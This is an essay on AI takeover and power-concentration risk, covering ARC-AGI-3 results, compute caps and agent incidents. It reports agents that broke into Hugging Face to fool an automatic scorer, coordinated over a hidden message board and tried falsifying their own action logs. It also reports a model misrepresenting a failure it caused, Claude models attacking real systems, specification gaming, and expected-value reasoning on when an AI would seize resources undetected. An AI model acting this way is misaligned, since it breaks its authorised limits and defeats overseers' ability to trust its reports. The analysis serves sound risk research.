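A simple calculation shows when the step would be reasonable for an AI that cares only about finishing its task. Let q be its chance of success if it stays within its permissions, and Q its chance if it seizes extra resources without anyone noticing. Let c be the chance that people catch it, in which case it fails. Seizing resources pays only if

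(1 − c) · Q > q.

For an accounting job with q = 0.95 and Q = 0.99, breaking the rules would improve the AI's chance of success only if the chance of discovery, c, were below about 4 percent. If c were 10 percent, the AI would succeed 89 percent of the time if it broke the rules and 95 percent if it didn't. For a very hard task with q = 0.5 and the same Q, breaking the rules would improve its chance of success even if c were 49 percent.

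An AI therefore has little reason to seek power when it does routine work, and much more when its goals are ambitious and monitoring is weak. More computing power could also add to the motive. If running more copies at higher speed made discovery less likely, an AI might start to seize resources even though its goal hadn't changed, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

An AI that cared about its instructions for their own sake would follow them even when it could gain by breaking them. Developers try to train models to be like this, but nobody knows how reliably the training works. *SysAdmin* cites an experiment in which agents told to beat a chess engine used specification gaming, which means meeting the literal wording of a goal in a way its author did not intend. This behavior shows that obedience is imperfect, but it is much weaker evidence of a general drive for power, because the agents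 were still trying to do their assigned task.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) likewise rejects the idea of rebellious machines but accepts that the systems pose risks. A catastrophe may not require a power-seeking AI. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores a "polycrisis" in which harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. For example, a society that can't agree on basic facts would find it harder to tax or regulate its richest companies.

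### What the academic literature leaves out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the unstated assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications. They kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They found a fragmented literature with bold but often unsupported claims. Many papers described AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share tied loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar inner states. Few covered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies in much detail.

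The criticism about inner states doesn't affect the argument from quantity, which doesn't assume that AI has any. The criticism about infrastructure and ownership is more relevant, because the size of an AI workforce depends on who owns the chips it runs on.

The review covers only peer-reviewed articles, so it leaves out most of the books, essays and reports in which the arguments first appeared, including Bostrom's book and Karnofsky's essay. Weak papers in the sample therefore don't show that the original arguments are weak. Bareis and colleagues also think these futures can't be proved or disproved, so researchers can judge only how plausible they are. They recommend focusing less on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI fits into society now.

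*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the existential-risk argument mainly a distraction from the extreme concentration of computing power. But if general AI run on large amounts of computing would be a dangerous power, then that concentration is part of the same danger, because whoever controls most of the chips would also control most of the AI workers.

### When the AI obeys and the owner is the danger

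Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is concerned with the danger from AI's human owners. In Gultasli's interview with him, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he warns that advanced AI could produce unprecedented concentrations of political, corporate and military power. He worries mainly that a few people could command an AI workforce that does not refuse orders.

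Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can decline to fire, officials can delay, and clerks can leak documents, so a would-be dictator has to persuade, pay or frighten them. Suppose that taking and holding a country requires a million supporters, and that $10 billion a year is available to reward them, or $10,000 each. If AI did 99 percent of their work, the ruler would need only 10,000 people and could pay each of them $1 million a year. The remaining supporters would be easier to buy and to watch.

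The AI in the argument from quantity does no physical work by definition, so people would still have to guard buildings and arrest opponents. Robots and autonomous weapons could reduce the number of people needed for this too. For now, the need for human soldiers is one of the better protections against such a takeover, though it is weaker in a country whose soldiers already obey unlawful orders.

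Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, regard the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of what could follow. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In this case, the company that made the model objected. If a government owned an equally capable model, or if the company's leaders were seeking power themselves, there might be nobody in that position to object.

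An owner's plan would also face fewer of the obstacles in Karnofsky's scenario, because the AIs would not have to hide from their owner, find property for their servers or earn money secretly. The owner would still have to deal with employees, other companies' AIs and, unless the owner were the head of state, a government that could cut off the electricity.

More obedience would only make the AIs more useful to a dictator. Aguirre warns that AI run by a few companies could also disempower most of humanity. Developers could train AI to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as many armies train their soldiers to do. That would restore some of the protection that human staff provide, but the AI would have to judge which orders are legitimate and sometimes resist the people in charge of it. This ability to resist would be dangerous in a system that judged badly, or that someone had trained to be secretly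 loyal to one person.

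## Do today's systems already combine adaptability with large computing power?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have enormous computing power, so the answer depends mainly on how adaptable their models are. The best models of late 2026 learn small, unfamiliar puzzle worlds in fewer steps than most people, but in office work they still make mistakes that a competent employee would catch. Groups of them have also broken into computers that nobody had told them to attack.

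### Games without instructions

The best-known test of adaptability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to find out by trial and error what the keys do, which shapes behave as objects and what counts as winning.

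According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games' designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Training on most of the internet should therefore help very little. Later levels of a game require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Random play sometimes gets through the first level but almost never gets further.

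If a fairly efficient human player needed h actions to finish a level and the AI needed a, the AI's score for that level is

(h ÷ a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can reason for as long as it likes between them without losing marks. The score therefore reflects how much a system learns from each piece of experience, and leaves out how much computing power it spends on the learning.

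Humans can solve every game in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one finished it. The baseline h comes from players who completed the level, so an AI that matches it probably does better than a typical member of the public.

### The rise in scores

In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Later scores appear in ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapted setup lets a model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

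| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | no official score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | no official score |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | no official score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | about 80% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

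With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the designers, who had expected AI to keep needing much more exploration than people even after it began to finish games. Astra kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were and which moves changed them. When researchers also let it run programs, it wrote small tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved.

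### Why the setup matters

The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model remembers between requests and which tools it can use. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap between Astra's two scores to this software. The title overstates the harness's role, because similar features only tripled the scores of OpenAI's previous model, so the harness can't fully explain Astra's score of 99.9 percent.

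ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same bare interface. A model can carry forward the notes it writes, but its private reasoning is discarded after each move. The Decoder attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent in July to this loss of reasoning. OpenAI objected to the setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and ran the model with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. Since September it has published scores from both kinds of setup.

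Although the standard setup is better for comparing companies, the adapted score is a better guide to danger, because an agent that escaped would run with whatever memory its developer had given it.

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust special setups. In early tests, researchers designed harnesses around a few of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. Much of the intelligence behind the higher score therefore came from the researchers. The adapters that ARC Prize now uses only manage a model's memory, so this objection hardly applies to them.

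More reasoning helped Astra mainly when it lacked memory. In the standard setup, which had no memory, its score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every effort level.

The games also give a rough idea of what this kind of adaptability costs. Astra's best run on a test set of 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. If the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the two would cost the same after about 15 months.

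Systems using much less computing power can already play these games fairly well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 contest that ran an open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. But Frieder designed the system for this contest and credits many separate design and training choices, so the result is weak evidence that a general worker would run on one card.

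### Why a full score would not prove AGI

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a full score would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games are small worlds with fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas real situations are often open-ended.

The games are also turn-based, which matters for the argument about danger. Nothing happens until the player moves, so an AI can think for an hour before acting. A human opponent would use that hour, and would also look for the AI's weaknesses, as the Dota players did.

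It is also hard to know how new the games still are to the models. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that developers had trained models on a lot of material resembling the two earlier tests in the series, whether deliberately or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours for numbered cells, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions, until few puzzles of that kind are really new to it. ARC Prize tried to make this harder by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. That should help, but outsiders can't check what the companies trained on.

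A result on the older ARC-AGI-2 shows that a model can be skilled at puzzles without being generally intelligent. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. In early 2025, leading models could barely solve these puzzles. The model that Frieder used is more than 2,000 times larger than Faisal's. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

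### Has AGI arrived?

Two prominent executives think artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, or very nearly has. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" and told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." Both have a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips.

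AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Others include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. The society found no generally accepted test, and nobody had tested Astra on several of the proposed abilities.

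The available results are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped formalise and verify it. This distinction matters more for deciding whether Astra is an AGI than for judging danger, because OpenAI has both systems and can run them together.

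*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) shows that whether Astra counts as AGI also depends on the definition. The case is strong if AGI means learning efficiently from little experience, weaker if it means outperforming people at most paid work, and weaker still if it means inventing new concepts. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI". Brockman's claim about an era is the hardest to test, because people usually recognise the start of an era only in retrospect.

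Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thought Astra looked impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities were.

### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

Marcus's prediction fits what happened when Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average, where 100 percent would mean that AI could take over the task.

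A score of 65 percent doesn't mean AI could do 65 percent of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had handed it in, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too small a token budget for the models it was evaluating, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

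The same model can work out the hidden rules of a strange game in fewer moves than a person. One likely reason for the difference is feedback. In a game, a player soon discovers a wrong idea because the move doesn't have the expected effect. In the experiment, nothing showed Astra that its interpretation was wrong. Hong and colleagues similarly found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. A plan to overpower people would require many judgements, and the planner might learn of a mistake only after the mistake had exposed the plan.

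But Epoch's standard is stricter than the argument from quantity requires. A capable person in an unfamiliar job might do no better than 65 percent in the first week. The models are also starting to meet Epoch's standard on some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

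If AGI means adapting to novel situations about as well as a capable person, the best models of late 2026 meet that standard in closed environments with quick feedback, but not yet in open-ended work where they have to detect their own mistakes.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

Even agents that fall short of this standard can do a lot together. The clearest example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

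OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks have no solution of the kind the instructions demand. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90 percent of the agents active on the board quickly took part.

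The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look like an honest solution. Stealing answers mattered less, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but believed it would help the group. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer but not about deceiving people.

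These agents had separate tasks, and nobody had given them a common goal, but they developed one because they all faced the same obstacle. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of them. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Recruiters sought out agents that had almost used up their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. This is much stronger evidence of cooperation than the shared quiz answers in Tan and colleagues' experiment, although the common aim was only to pass a test.

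Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time to work. It also wasted an enormous amount of effort. Within hours, the agents could produce the code that marked success on any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this nonexistent check, and adding more agents did not correct the mistake.

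The attack faded on July 12. Many runs had ended by then, including those of the main coordinators, and the break-in had produced little that helped fool the scorer. The group was also tiny compared with those in the argument from quantity. The chips that Li and Bye expect by the end of 2027 could run at least 25,000 times as many agents.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to study, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but they caught it making errors, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. Their counts are therefore probably more reliable than their descriptions of what particular agents were thinking. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might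 be the last. A more capable group of agents might not leave its plans where investigators could read them.

OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but a model that breaks no rules in a test could still break them often enough to matter at scale. If a model broke the rules 1 percent of the time, a test of 300 cases would have about a 5 percent chance of finding no violation, but at that rate 300,000 out of 30 million agents would break them.

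### Real computers that models took for simulations

Anthropic's own incidents had a different cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

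Adapting to a situation includes noticing when it differs from its description. The models were skilled enough to get into strangers' computers, but they failed to act on the signs that the computers belonged to strangers. A more adaptable or more careful model might have stopped. Greater adaptability can therefore reduce the risk of accidents, even though it would make a deliberate attack more dangerous.

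### When more agents do worse

At Hugging Face, the agents achieved more because there were many of them. Two studies from November 2026 found that using more agents can also make results worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams did less checking, and they ignored or deflected problems more often. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

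*Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which users had to share resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. An agent that works for a single user has little reason to leave anything for the rest, so a million agents with a million clients could easily interfere with one another.

These studies give a good reason not to estimate a group's ability by multiplying one agent's ability by the number of copies. They are weaker evidence against danger than against high productivity, because a careless team is more likely to cause an accident. The first study also found a remedy that worked, which was to assign responsibility clearly, and the agents at OpenAI found a version of it themselves when one began handing out work.

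### Little visible harm so far

Epoch AI's data, which Stewart introduced in October 2026, show no rise in cyber incidents since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. One would expect more cyberattacks if many people already had agents capable enough to be dangerous, so this counts against the most alarming view of present models. But the data cover only about four months since the release, and victims can take longer than that to discover a break-in. Defenders can also use the new models, which may hide an increase in attempted attacks. And companies put filters against hacking on the models they sell, whereas OpenAI had switched these off for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

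METR assessed the risk more directly in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that the public version of the report left out, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

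Limited capability protects people only while the limits last. METR was judging the models of July 2026, when the best score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 was 30 percent. By November it was about 80 percent.

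## Would limits on computing power contain the danger?

If the danger is adaptability multiplied by computing power, limiting either one should reduce it. Computing power looks easier to limit, because an inspector can count chips but can't easily measure how well a program would cope with something new. But limiting computing power doesn't by itself cap the number of AI workers, which is N = C/c, where C is the computing power available and c is the amount each worker needs. Whenever c halves, the limit has to halve too, or the same chips will run twice as many workers.

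### Chips are easier to find than software

People can copy software for almost nothing, send it across borders and change it in an instant, but AI chips, as Aguirre points out, are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. ASML alone builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and a few firms such as NVIDIA, AMD and Google design them. A government could therefore enforce a limit with the cooperation of a handful of companies, and most computer users would never notice it.

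The chips are also concentrated geographically. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to figures from Epoch AI that Stewart reports. An agreement between those two governments would cover more than four fifths of that computing power. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026", puts the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site that large would be very hard to run in secret.

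Smaller quantities of computing hardware are harder to trace. In the fifteen months to June 2025, China reported buying $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported selling only $0.6 billion worth to China. Stewart says the discrepancy doesn't prove smuggling, though it fits the pattern of established cases. At $80,000 to $150,000 per server, the $3.2 billion gap amounts to 21,000 to 40,000 servers, enough hardware for a serious AI project.

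Aguirre proposes making chips harder to misuse. A chip's reply to a signed message could show roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 150 kilometres from the sender. Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. Firmware updates could add some of these features to existing chips, but a robust version would require new hardware.

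### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre proposes two hard limits. The total computation behind a model's output, including training, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. By Aguirre's rough conversion, 10^18 FLOP/s is about 1,000 H100 chips, so the speed limit is equivalent to about 100,000 chips.

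The training cap mainly limits how capable a model can become, and the running cap limits how fast it can work or how many copies of it can run. Aguirre accepts that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. But regulators can measure and verify computing power.

Under the counting rule, an output's computing total includes every computation that could have changed it, even by other models, back to the last point where a person made a significant change. The total for a small model that learned from a larger one's answers would therefore include the larger one's training. The rule also suits the argument from quantity, because copies that read one another's notes would count together, while copies that never communicate would count separately. But an inspector would have to know which copies had exchanged messages, and the agents that attacked Hugging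 Face did so without OpenAI's permission.

Aguirre imagines the United States first asking companies to stop any training run above the cap, then negotiating with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would eventually oversee the limits. It could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety. Countries that did not join would lose access to the best hardware.

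The training cap is loose enough that Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used only half of what Aguirre would allow. How strict the running cap is depends on how much computing a human-level mind needs, and estimates differ enormously. According to Coefficient Giving's *new report on how much computational power it takes*, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AGI modelled on the brain, puts the figure at 10^14 or less in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He also cites a median Metaculus forecast of 3 × 10^17.

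| Estimate | FLOP/s for one mind | Minds in one system at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 1 million |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | about 330 |
| Carlsmith, very unlikely to need more | 10^21 | none at full speed |

The first row is close to an estimate based on Epoch AI's count of GPT-5 workers. If 480,000 H100s supported 7 million workers, 100,000 would support about 1.5 million. That is far fewer than the hundreds of millions in Karnofsky's scenario, but they would still form a very large organisation. The owner could also run more systems, as long as the systems did not communicate with each other.

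Aguirre doesn't claim that the caps would prevent this. They are mainly meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. For AGI, Aguirre calls such a limit "a somewhat blunt tool" that is unlikely to work unless it is quite low. Aguirre relies more on licensing and liability. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would have to pay for any harm the systems did, even if no one could prove negligence. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

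### The same cap allows more each year

The strongest reason to doubt that a fixed cap on computing power would contain the danger is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance for less. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents per question to 0.04 cents.

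At that rate, the same spending buys

13 × 13 = 169

times as much after two years. If the computing needed fell as fast as the price, a system at Aguirre's running cap would go from 1.5 million workers to about 250 million. To keep the number at 1.5 million, the agency would have to lower the cap to about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or roughly 600 H100s. It would then be policing clusters too small to meet Aguirre's original threshold for reporting.

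Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A cap on computing power designed around the first AGI would therefore be set when the cost of matching that AGI was falling fastest. However, they suggest that some of the early fall happens because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it. That part of the fall doesn't reduce the number of chips the AI needs.

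Price is a rough guide to computing for other reasons too. A cap counted in FLOP loosens when a task takes fewer operations, but not when chips get cheaper. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of the same hardware performance fell about 30 percent a year. If that accounts for part of the 13-fold fall, removing it leaves about 9-fold a year (13 × 0.7), or about 83-fold over two years. Companies may also sell AI at a loss to win customers. A cheap model that matches an old exam score may adapt less well than the expensive model that first achieved it.

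Other measures show much smaller price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Over two years, that is a factor of 4.3 instead of 169. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled the fall in the price per token. Zhu's index is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks that the models may have seen in training changes its estimate by 0.49 log points a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

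Aguirre mentions another study, in which the computation needed to reach a given performance at recognising images fell 2.5-fold a year. The study measures computation directly, but for a much simpler task. Starting from 1.5 million workers, a fixed running cap would allow about 6 million after two years on Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, 9 million on the image-recognition rate and 250 million on Roodman and Bye's. Even the lowest figure is a fourfold increase, so any useful cap would need regular cuts. Aguirre concedes that caps will get harder to maintain but thinks they would still gain valuable time.

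### Models that anyone can download

A training cap also can't undo past training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

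A cap that stopped only the leading developers would shrink these gaps. Developers behind them could keep training until they reached the same limit, and within a year many organisations might have models as capable as the best closed ones.

Running the models would still take chips. In 2025, the best open models that fitted on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. But a person with one card can run only a few agents, and someone who wants a million needs a data centre. If the danger comes from the number of agents, a cap on the computing used to run models is therefore more useful than a cap on the computing used to train them.

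Some attacks need far less computing than a million agents would use. In an offline test that Stewart describes, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The model failed against Chrome. No practical cap would prevent someone from using $1,000 worth of computing, so people would need other defenses, such as faster delivery of fixes.

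### An AGI on a gaming computer

Byrnes thinks AGI might need so little computing power that caps on it would hardly matter. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI and that the human brain proves a better one exists. The brain's design fits in a fairly small genome, and the same design let people learn to farm, do science and build rockets. An AI that worked on similar principles could learn most things for itself, without a vast training run on human text.

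The estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s comes from counting signals in the brain. The brain has about 10^14 connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, so there are at most about 10^14 signals per second. Byrnes allows one arithmetic operation per signal. A high-end gaming card of 2023 could do nearly that many operations (8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s). Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that, after a few years of work on efficiency, one gaming computer with such a card could run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

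Training might be cheap too. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a mind that learned at 10^14 FLOP/s for twenty years would use

10^14 × 6.3 × 10^8 ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is about 16,000 times less than Aguirre's training cap, and well under the reporting threshold. Byrnes expects developers could compress the training into a couple of weeks, which would take about 600 gaming cards on these figures. In this scenario, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train an AGI, and monitoring the giant data centres would help only a little. Any chips that a cap had kept idle would add to Shulman's "dry tinder".

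The main objection is that nobody has found such an algorithm, despite decades of neuroscience and enormous rewards for success. The brain shows that one exists, but people may still be far from finding it. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Language models might find the better algorithm, but Byrnes expects them to remain ordinary research tools.

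Other objections concern how much memory such an AI would need. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader pointed to people with extraordinary memories. A hundred gigabytes would not fit on the gaming card. The researcher Jacob Cannell argues that training would take about 1,000 graphics chips because of the memory it needs. Many companies could still afford that many chips.

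The comparison with a human lifetime also assumes that programmers can match the brain's efficiency. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* discusses a forecast that puts a lifetime of brain computation at about 10^24 FLOP, then multiplies it by about 1,000 because computers may learn less efficiently. The result is 10^27 FLOP, which equals Aguirre's cap. The cap could therefore be about right or a thousand times too high, depending on a factor that nobody has measured. Today's most capable systems do need very large training runs, so Byrnes's argument is a weak reason to oppose training caps, though it is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

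### Using the chips for something other than agents

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggest changing what the computing power is used for. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the danger from AI agents grows with the computing they have, because people can't specify every goal they give an agent without loopholes. With more computing, an agent can search more plans, so it is more likely to find one that satisfies the wording of its goal but does harm.

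Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that might explain the data. A second part would answer questions by giving the probability that a statement is true, allowing for uncertainty about the theories. The training objective would have a single best solution, and more computing would bring the system closer to it. A Scientist AI should therefore become more accurate and safer as it gets more chips.

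Even a forecast can influence events. If an AI predicts that a candidate will lose an election, some supporters may stay at home. To avoid this, the Scientist AI could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Scientists could use such a system to choose experiments, and companies could have it estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability were too high.

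The threshold would have to be very strict for a large population of agents. Suppose the system let through actions with up to a one in a million chance of serious harm. If agents took ten million actions a day, each at that limit, they would cause about ten serious accidents a day.

The proposal has several problems. A short program could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve some goal and then carrying out that action. More computing would make the predictor's answers more accurate, which would also make them more useful to a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues propose a filter to withhold answers that break ethical guidelines, but someone who controlled the system might remove it. The claim that more computing brings more safety also assumes that training approaches the single best solution, which finite training runs may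 not do.

Companies want agents because agents do work, so a safer alternative would not by itself stop anyone from building them. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. More computing also does not always make agents behave worse. The paper cites experiments in which models became more prone to deception as training increased, but in OpenAI's later test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target where an earlier model often had not. Unlike caps, the proposal does address the problem that the world will keep making chips and people will want to use them.

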